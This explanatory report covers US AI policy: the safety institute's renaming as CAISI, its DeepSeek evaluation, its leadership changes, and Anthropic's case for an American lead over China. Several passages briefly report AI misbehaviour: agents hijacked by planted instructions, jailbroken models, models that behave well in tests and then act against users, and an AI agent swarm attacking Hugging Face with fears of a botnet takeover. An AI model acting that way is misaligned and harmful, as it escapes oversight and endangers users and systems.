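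The memorandum made the institute the main point of contact between the government and AI developers. The institute had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier (most advanced) models before their public release, FedScoop reported. It had already reached testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The American Institute of Physics listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks to check, while the Energy Department would handle nuclear risks. In a fact sheet archived by The American Presidency Project, the White House promised stronger arrangements for the institute to work with the intelligence agencies and the Defense and Energy departments. The memorandum also made rivals' operations against the American AI industry a top-tier target for US intelligence.

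On 20 November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the first members, which included the Pentagon, the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and ten of the Energy Department's laboratories. They would test AI models for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. NIST wrote that this work would serve the "imperative to maintain American leadership in AI development" and keep adversaries from misusing American innovation.

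That wording is close to the race framing, though the institute announcing it still had "safety" in its name. Trump had won the presidential election two weeks earlier, so officials may have chosen some of the wording to make the institute look useful to the next administration. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the White House had put American leadership at the top of its memorandum before the election.

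### What Lutnick kept and what he added

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) follows the memorandum closely in places. Lutnick named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks CAISI would test for, the same three that Biden's officials had assigned to the institute. Testing would remain voluntary. CAISI would still be industry's main contact in government and work with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies.

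| | Founding, November 2023 | Memorandum and taskforce, late 2024 | Lutnick, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to study | Emerging risks in general, discrimination, privacy | Cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear risks, infrastructure, military capabilities | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and hidden flaws in adversaries' AI |
| Stated purpose | Technological progress for the common good | Safety, security and American leadership | American innovation, security and dominance of standards |
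| Work abroad | Cooperation with allies' institutes | Hosting a network of safety institutes | Opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation |

Lutnick called the risks on his list "demonstrable", and he did not mention loss of control, which Kyle had raised in Munich. A test can show whether a model gives useful help with a chemical weapon, but it is harder to demonstrate that a future system will escape human control. Lutnick's list only gave examples, so it did not forbid CAISI to study loss of control. His statement also left out discrimination and the authentication of AI-generated content, both part of the 2023 plans for the institute.

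Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" but gave no examples. The complaint fits the institute poorly, since its tests were voluntary and NIST's standards do not bind companies. He may have had the Biden administration's wider AI policy in mind. Critics of the race framing similarly accuse people of invoking national security to get something else they want. Lutnick's own statement is open to that accusation, because he promised to free innovators from old restrictions in the name of security and then gave CAISI the task of promoting American industry.

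The aim of dominating standards is the clearest example of this overlap. International standards affect how companies build and test their products, and a company whose methods become the standard has less to change than its competitors. American companies would benefit if the US wrote the rules, whether or not anyone built superintelligence. Lutnick wanted the US to lead in much the same commercial sense as David Sacks did, and he did not mention AGI or a decisive strategic advantage.

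CAISI's duty to assess other countries' AI was more of a departure. Lutnick told it to compare the capabilities of American and adversary systems, follow the adoption of foreign AI, and report on "the state of international AI competition". He also asked it to look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. Safety researchers worry that any advanced model, including American ones, might behave well in tests and then act against its users. Lutnick promised that CAISI would look for threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", but he mentioned covert behaviour only in connection with adversaries.

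Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School a month later, saw the renaming as a pivot from a vision of AI governance that emphasised long-term risks and public accountability to one that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness first. This describes the difference between the institute of 2023 and CAISI fairly well. It is less accurate about the institute Lutnick inherited, which by the end of 2024 was chairing a taskforce with the Pentagon and the NSA.

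### Testing DeepSeek

In July 2025 Trump's AI Action Plan, the administration's main statement of AI policy, directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI published its evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 30 September. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others it had built privately with universities and other agencies.

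The results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* favoured the American models on almost every measure:

- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance across 13 benchmarks.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.
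- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

When testers used a common technique for jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

A gap that large is unlikely to be an accident, and it matters to any company choosing a model for customer service, but its cause is less clear. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic keep GPT-5 and Opus 4 on their own servers, where they can add further protections. The fairest American comparison is gpt-oss, which people can also download, but NIST's announcement gives a single jailbreaking figure for the American models together, so readers cannot tell whether the gap arises because DeepSeek's models are Chinese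 or because they are downloadable. The distinction also affects what the figure means for weapons and crime, because a determined criminal can try to remove the safeguards altogether from a downloaded model, whichever country it came from.

CAISI also tested DeepSeek's newer V3.1 and still judged R1-0528 to be the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. The age of R1-0528 is therefore a weak defence of DeepSeek, even though the model dates from 28 May and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

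CAISI found one American model that was cheaper than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance, which does not mean that American models are generally cheaper. It reported the figures for hijacked agents and party narratives as ratios, which are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. One agent is 12 times as likely as another to obey malicious instructions if the rates are 12% and 1%, but also if they are 100% and about 8%. The test of political content covered only one government's narratives, so a model trained in China was always likely to do worse on it.

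Outsiders can rerun the public benchmarks but not the private ones, so they have to trust CAISI on part of the evidence. CAISI had reasons to want the American models to do better. It serves as the American AI industry's main contact in government, both American developers in the comparison had agreed to work with it, and NIST describes it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". These interests don't show that its measurements were wrong, but they are a reason to want someone else to repeat them.

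Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This was a much broader conclusion than the tests could support, because CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company, and none from countries such as France or Canada. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the term "adversary AI", which applied a judgment about China's government to a company's products.

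The evaluation could support either side of the argument about racing. If DeepSeek trailed far behind, the US had less reason to fear losing its lead and could take more time over safety. But NIST also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Anyone who thinks the contest is over whose technology the world uses would worry more about that figure than about any benchmark score. CAISI later ranked DeepSeek V4 Pro against other models on nine public benchmarks, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The wider use of public tests makes that ranking easier to check.

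### Three choices of director

Staff changes since 2025 do not clearly explain the change of mission, because the administration did not simply replace safety researchers with people who believed in the race. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that he lasted four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that the department removed him after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. According to the department's account in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), Burns was still in the process of joining when officials "decided to move in a different direction".

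If the Post's report is right, Burns was removed because he had worked at Anthropic rather than because of his views on China. Anthropic itself took a hard line on China, as Chhabra's Senate testimony four months earlier had shown. None of these reports includes Burns's own opinion of the rivalry. His removal suggests that having worked at a company with strong views on beating China did not protect him when the White House disliked that company for other reasons. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute involving the company and the Pentagon.

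Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had a more conventional government career. He had worked at the Office of Naval Research, run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, and spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. The Commerce Department said he would help America lead the world in evaluating frontier models. He resigned in July, after three months. A department official then said that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In April, the department had called him the "next Director" and had not described the appointment as temporary.

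Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director. The department had set no date for a permanent appointment, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). These changes in leadership gave CAISI little chance to develop a settled view of its own about China, and they make its output unreliable evidence of what any one director believed.

### More access, more secrecy and the same budget

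CAISI gained access to more companies' models during the same unstable months. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their systems before release. The agreements built on earlier voluntary ones, and officials had renegotiated the terms to fit Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, so CAISI now worked with five leading American developers.

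By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Safety researchers had asked governments to do this kind of testing, and it expanded under an administration that had removed the word "safety" from the institute's name. TRAINS also continued, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

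The new agreements allowed testing in classified settings, although Lutnick had given CAISI the lead only on unclassified evaluations. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, argued that companies could not carry out national-security tests on their own, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. She has a point, since a software company does not normally know which details of a weapon the government keeps secret, but outsiders cannot check classified results.

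On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced AI. The process would be classified, which left the public with less to check. If a model met a set threshold, the government would ask its developer for up to 30 days' access before release. CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access* notes that developers could refuse.

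Around the same time, White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of them. The Journal's sources said some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Senator Ted Budd wrote about the reports to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, in *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

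CAISI and the British institute reported jointly on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so any halt was incomplete. If CAISI continues to publish its findings on Chinese models and keeps its findings on American ones secret, the public will hear only about the Chinese models' weaknesses.

In August the White House introduced a classified cybersecurity review for frontier models. Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, had asked for a public framework based on technical evidence and had asked which agencies would decide whether a model was a security risk. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a classified process could favour the largest AI companies, which already have security teams and contacts in government.

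CAISI has done this work on a small budget, which did not grow with its new name and security mission. It received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two previous years. The British institute had several times as much. Kratsios told a House committee in July 2026 that CAISI could use more resources because the experts it needs can easily earn more at private companies (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

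Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has sponsored a bill that would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year, though he thinks it will eventually need about $100 million. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. At the July hearing, Obernolte argued for CAISI by citing OpenAI's disclosure that its AI had attacked the company Hugging Face. He called the attack a "loss of control", the older safety concern that Lutnick had left out a year earlier.

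### The international network and another change of words

In the same week in 2024 that it launched TRAINS, the US institute hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Members and other organisations had committed more than $11 million to research, including $3.8 million from the US foreign aid agency, according to ANSI's *US Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). NIST has since carried news from an "International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science", which appears to be the same network under a new name. The new name includes neither "safety" nor "security", and describes technical work that governments can do together without agreeing on which dangers matter most or whether anyone should win a race.

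On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their official communications, and NIST has said that it is updating its communications to comply. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the new term for now covers everything in the existing legal definition of AI, so in federal documents it can refer to an ordinary chatbot. An American official who writes about leading the world in super intelligence may therefore only mean leading it in AI, and the phrase alone is no longer evidence that the official expects anyone to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

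## Anthropic's case for a democratic lead over China

Anthropic and the White House both want the US to stay ahead of China in AI, although the White House reportedly rejected Collin Burns as director of CAISI because he had worked at Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to build advanced AI more safely. Tarun Chhabra, a main architect of the 2022 chip controls, later joined it as head of national security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for an American lead since 2023. In September 2026 he also called on AI developers to slow down, but only as much as their lead over China would allow.

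### From avoiding races to leading one

In March 2023 Anthropic published *Core Views on AI Safety*. It warned that rapid AI progress might set off competitive races in which companies or nations deployed untrustworthy AI systems. It also said Anthropic had finished the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The statement named no country as a rival, and Anthropic still held the older safety view that the race itself was the danger.

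Four months later Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that the US must secure its AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the models on company servers. He wanted this to maintain the American lead and to keep the technology away from bad actors. Anthropic announced its first deal to supply American defence and intelligence agencies in November 2024, sixteen months after the testimony. His support for a lead therefore came before the defence business, although a company can form its opinions with future customers in mind.

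Amodei turned the idea into a strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which was mostly about the good AI could do. He proposed an "entente", a term he credited to a forthcoming paper from RAND, the research organisation that Jason Matheny runs. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, build more powerful AI quickly and deny adversaries the chips and equipment to do the same. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that joined. Eventually its adversaries would be better off giving up the competition.

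This was close to the plan Leopold Aschenbrenner had published in June, including the offer at the end. In 2023, Anthropic had treated the speed of competing nations as a source of danger, but Amodei now wanted one group of nations to move fast.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones in some respects and cost less. Many people took this to show that the chip controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release made the controls "even more existentially important". He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China could not get millions of chips, only the US and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He thought this temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI.

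That last step is a cautious version of the claim about decisive strategic advantage. Amodei did not see DeepSeek's success as a failure of the controls. He argued that cheaper training lets a developer get more out of every chip, so chips stay valuable. This reasoning is sound within limits, but it means that Chinese progress and Chinese failure both count in favour of the controls. Chhabra's testimony later raised the same difficulty.

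### The argument of May 2026

The company's fullest statement is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. In the other they are only a few months ahead, and China has put AI to work faster in its army and economy. The argument has four steps:

1. Computing power decides which country has the best AI models.
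2. Chinese developers lack it, and keep up by getting round export controls and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's.
3. Closing both routes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.
4. A lead of that size would leave room for safety, and for talks with China about it.

To support the first step, Anthropic cites an analysis of the plans of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The analysis projects that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic concedes that China has talented researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data. But it argues that better algorithms cannot make up for the shortage of chips, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that produce those algorithms.

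The evidence for the workarounds is more mixed. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in south-east Asian data centres, which doesn't breach the rules because they cover the sale of chips but not their remote use. Much of what the public knows about distillation comes from the American companies that complain about it.

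ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* collects several outside estimates that can be used to check the size of the promised lead. The research group Epoch estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones on average. The think tank IFP calculates that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation lets the Chinese labs close about half of that gap, though there is little evidence for this figure.

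On these numbers, stopping distillation completely would bring the lead to about 13 months, close to the bottom of Anthropic's range. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if the lead grows by the same amount with each doubling, each one adds 3.25 months. Reaching 24 months, the top of the range, would then take between seven and eight doublings, or about 170 times China's computing power. That looks out of reach unless the leader's advantage compounds, which it may, because Anthropic expects the gap in chips to widen and AI to speed up AI research.

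The fourth step matters most to people who care about safety. Anthropic argues that if Chinese labs are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025, and cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's model was easy to jailbreak. It supports talks with Chinese experts but thinks they are most likely to succeed if America has a large advantage.

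Amodei had also argued on a podcast in February that two countries with equally powerful AI would be less stable than two nuclear powers, because each might believe it could win a war. According to The News International's *Anthropic CEO urges US to block AI chip sales to China*, he compared selling China Nvidia's H200 chips to selling North Korea nuclear weapons. A clear lead would remove the uncertainty about who would win, but it would also give the country behind a reason to act before the gap grows, as Aschenbrenner's plan would.

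Anthropic rejects the word "race", which it thinks suggests a finish line and a permanent winner. It expects a continuing contest in which each side tries to shape the rules. However, it also hopes to "lock in" the lead, and it says a lead attracts allies and talent, which then extend the lead. It does not claim that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate for ever, but it relies on part of the reasoning behind that claim.

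### Jeffrey Ding's objections

The most thorough reply came two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how new technologies spread. He accused Anthropic of treating its beliefs as religious doctrine and identified seven of its assumptions.

The first is that the next two years will decide the contest. Ding points out that Amodei once expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, whereas the new paper is about 2028, and says he has been hearing since 2017 that AGI is two years away. The dates conflict less than he suggests, because AI that arrived in 2027 would still exist in 2028. His stronger point is that chip controls may push China to build its own chip industry, and if AI's effects take a decade, that drawback has time to outweigh the benefit.

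Anthropic also assumes that new abilities will spread so fast that an army could use them within "weeks, not years". Ding traced that timescale to a discussion of drone development in Ukraine. His research on more than ten earlier technologies found much slower change. Electricity took decades to transform armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. For a time, even a team of three OpenAI engineers that let AI write all its code had to spend every Friday cleaning up the results.

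This objection is convincing for armies and factories, which have to retrain people and replace equipment, but weaker for hacking. Anthropic reports that Firefox, with access to its Mythos model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker could presumably look for bugs just as quickly. One reader also complained that Ding gave only one sentence to the possibility that AI will rapidly improve itself, which is the main reason to think AI might differ from electricity.

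Third, he disputes that China would make better use of AI than the US if their models were equally good. He argues that China has a "diffusion deficit". Chinese businesses, for example, have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, despite strong domestic suppliers. He also finds that China lags well behind the US in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian and military industry. Anthropic offers little evidence to the contrary beyond Beijing's plans and spending, which don't show that it will succeed in spreading AI.

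Ding then questions whether only two futures are possible. China could keep pace in AI without entrenching authoritarian rule worldwide, just as the American internet did not bring democracy to China, Russia or Iran. The technology also does not divide neatly by country, since Perplexity, an American AI company, lets its subscribers use a Chinese model. The two scenarios leave out the case that would best test Anthropic's advice, in which the US tightens its controls and China keeps up anyway.

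Anthropic claims that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos first, the Communist Party would have had first access to a system able to find and combine software flaws. Chinese rules do require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, and Ding agrees that these rules might apply. But according to a study he cites, the rules are ambiguous and officials probably could not handle the number of reports. He is also unconvinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

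He is least persuasive on distillation. He warns that Anthropic's broad language could hurt American developers, then suggests that Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle claims about pirated books, is a poor judge of other people's copying. Anthropic may be hypocritical, but that doesn't affect how much Chinese labs gain from American models. ChinaTalk reports that one campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges with Claude. This suggests that distillation is very useful to Chinese developers, though it doesn't prove that they depend on it.

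The remaining assumption is that a close race makes developers less responsible. Ding doubts that a large American lead would produce safer AI. He welcomes Anthropic's interest in talks with China, but argues that tighter chip controls will undermine them, especially if governments later want to verify an agreement using features built into the chips. He allows that the controls may still be justified, but criticizes Anthropic for not acknowledging this tradeoff.

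### Whether a lead makes the leader careful

To support his doubt, Ding cites a mathematical model that Nick Bostrom built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). The model describes teams that can trade safety for speed and helps show when a lead would make AI safer.

Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so taking care slows it down. The team with the highest score wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster.

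Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is then worth almost *s* − *d* to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The rival does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety is no higher than *d*/*e*. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

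If the lead is 0.1 and the enmity is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. If the lead doubles to 0.2, safety rises to 0.5, so Anthropic is right that a longer lead lets the leader take more care. But if the policy that doubled the lead also doubled the enmity to 0.8, safety falls back to 0.25. This makes Ding's worry about chip controls precise, since they help only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

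The sentence Ding quotes from the paper on the model concerns teams that know only their own capability. In that case, adding more teams makes things worse in some conditions and better in others. This is relevant to how many labs should compete, but not to whether a large lead is safer than a small one. On the size of the lead, the model supports Anthropic more than Ding implies.

A bigger problem for Anthropic is that the model describes competing teams, and the US has several. The lead that matters is the one over the nearest competitor, which may be another American company. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of one of Amodei's later essays, reports his view that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If OpenAI is two months behind Anthropic, a two-year lead over China does little to relieve the pressure on Anthropic to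 cut corners. A national lead would make AI development safer only if the American companies agreed to slow down together or the government made them.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, have modelled a race between two players in more detail. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the model's four possible outcomes: both sides pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm, but taking away its chips does not stop it.

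That finding should not count for too much against chip controls, because a follower that cannot get chips may still want to sprint but be unable to, and for Anthropic's purposes this would be enough. However, controls work only as long as governments can enforce them, whereas persuading Chinese leaders that AI is dangerous would protect everyone even if China later got the chips.

### Slowing down, within the lead

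Amodei remained firm on chips during the summer of 2026. In a letter of 27 July, quoted in *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), he wrote that China could not build models more powerful than America's without American chips. He feared that the Chinese government might use such models to gain permanent military superiority. He denied that Anthropic had ever wanted to ban open models, but thought they were riskier than closed ones wherever they came from.

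In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another essay from 2026, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He revived the idea of a coalition of democracies, whose members would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would have to give up AI-powered repression at home, and he hoped the whole world would eventually join. He also asked for binding rules in the US, including compulsory tests of advanced models and a government power to block their release.

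He thanked Matheny, among others, for comments on a draft. Two years after he borrowed the idea of an entente from RAND, he was still in touch with the people who had shaped the Biden administration's approach to China, though the acknowledgement doesn't show who influenced whom.

The largest change came on 12 September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

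He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

China's progress limits how far the second step can go. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as they led "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party". If they slowed by more, Chinese projects would overtake them. He therefore wanted to keep the lead "as large as possible". Amodei revised his view on speed in the essay, but he still treated the race as a limit on how far anyone should slow down. That week,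 he described his view to CBS News as "a hawkish position on China", according to Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026).

| Text | Lead over China | Speed of development |
|---|---|---|
| *Core Views on AI Safety*, March 2023 | Names no rival | Racing could lead to unsafe AI |
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | Democracies should gain a clear advantage | Democracies should build quickly |
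| *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, January 2025 | Chip controls protect it, and it might last | China should be slower |
| *2028*, May 2026 | 12 to 24 months | A lead leaves time for safety |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | As large as possible | Slow down, but not by more than the lead |

Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on safety could greatly reduce the danger. But in the second part of his essay, which he published on 30 November, he put the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker. If China kept going at its present speed, taking even one extra year would use up all or nearly all of that lead.

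ChinaTalk suggests that American companies could slow down without losing their whole lead. Chinese developers copy a good deal from American ones, by such means as distillation and buying training data once it has become cheap. If American companies hold back new models for six months, Chinese labs have about six months' worth fewer models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change. Restricting the computing power of American labs would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If this is right, Amodei's limit is looser than he thinks. The argument depends on Chinese progress coming largely from copying, which nobody has measured well.

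Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Chinese models had trailed American ones on benchmarks throughout the previous year, yet people kept saying that China was catching up. Qian thinks the threshold for a sufficient lead is more psychological than technical, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation. If Amodei named a lead he would accept, such as six months, others could judge when the US had room to slow down and could hold him to it.

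He has at least acted within the limit. In the second part of the essay, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A full 90-day stop would use up about half of a six-month lead, and this rule would use up less because other research could continue.

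Amodei still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the chip controls but thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei acknowledges. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that every country joined. Amodei also argues that AI can bring great benefits and that careful companies can build it safely. If those two reasons are enough to rule out a pause, he would oppose one whatever China did.

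### Asking for China's help while limiting its chips

Amodei accepts that the last of his three steps needs China's agreement. The New Indian Express lists four possible levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third would limit how fast AI can improve itself, and is modelled on the SALT treaties, in which the US and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles. Such a limit would have the same problem as Hendrycks's deterrence plan, because nobody outside a data centre can see what is being trained there.

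In the same essay, Amodei asks the US not to sell China advanced chips or chipmaking equipment. He also asks for action against smuggling and against Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Chinese officials paid more attention to these requests than to the offer of cooperation. A foreign ministry spokesman complained of fearmongering, and the state newspaper Global Times wrote that the essay was "packed with containment provisions", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

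China would probably have criticised any American essay that called a Chinese lead a "grave danger", and its public statements are a poor guide to what its negotiators would accept. The essay's restraint did not gain it support in Washington either, where President Trump called the demand for a slowdown a conspiracy that could let China get ahead. But China's reaction shows why the race model's *e* matters. Anthropic's plan depends on increasing the lead without making China much more hostile, and nobody at the company has published an estimate of how much the plan would increase that hostility.

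### Defence work and the dispute with the Department of War

In November 2024, a month after Amodei proposed the entente, Anthropic announced an arrangement with Amazon's cloud business and the data company Palantir to supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million and made similar awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critical post on the EA Forum, argues that Amodei's fear of the Chinese Communist Party helps him justify this work.

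The contract led to an open conflict between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In February 2026 the department threatened to cut ties. Amodei did not give way, and on 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant mainly to keep foreign adversaries out of American systems.

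Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for expressing its views. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate order based on another law. The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies until the courts made a final decision on whether the government's actions were legal.

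The dispute is strong evidence against the simplest charge of capture, that Anthropic had adopted the Pentagon's priorities or cared most about its contracts. If so, it would have accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban. Anthropic risked much more than $200 million, because companies that sell to the Pentagon might also have had to stop using Claude.

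But Amodei defended his refusal while insisting that AI should help democracies defeat their autocratic adversaries, so the quarrel was not about China. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he accepts that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies and asks for a prohibition only on their use at home. Both positions follow from the view he took in 2024, that AI makes tyranny easier and that democracies must be strong without becoming tyrannical themselves. Anthropic lost a customer through the ban, but less than three months later its paper on 2028 praised the Trump administration's export plans.

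### Who gains from the argument

The commercial interest is easier to find than the military one. KPBS notes that Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and by some measures as good. This threatens Anthropic's prices. Anthropic hopes for a future in which Chinese AI companies no longer compete for customers outside "a narrow group of autocracies". It also wants Congress to make distillation clearly illegal and the government to promote American AI abroad. Its shareholders would welcome all of this even if China were a democracy.

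Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was also winning the commercial race and had told investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A slowdown that applies to everyone hurts the leader less than a company trying to catch up. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, similarly complained that the November proposals would let established labs write the rules and keep others out.

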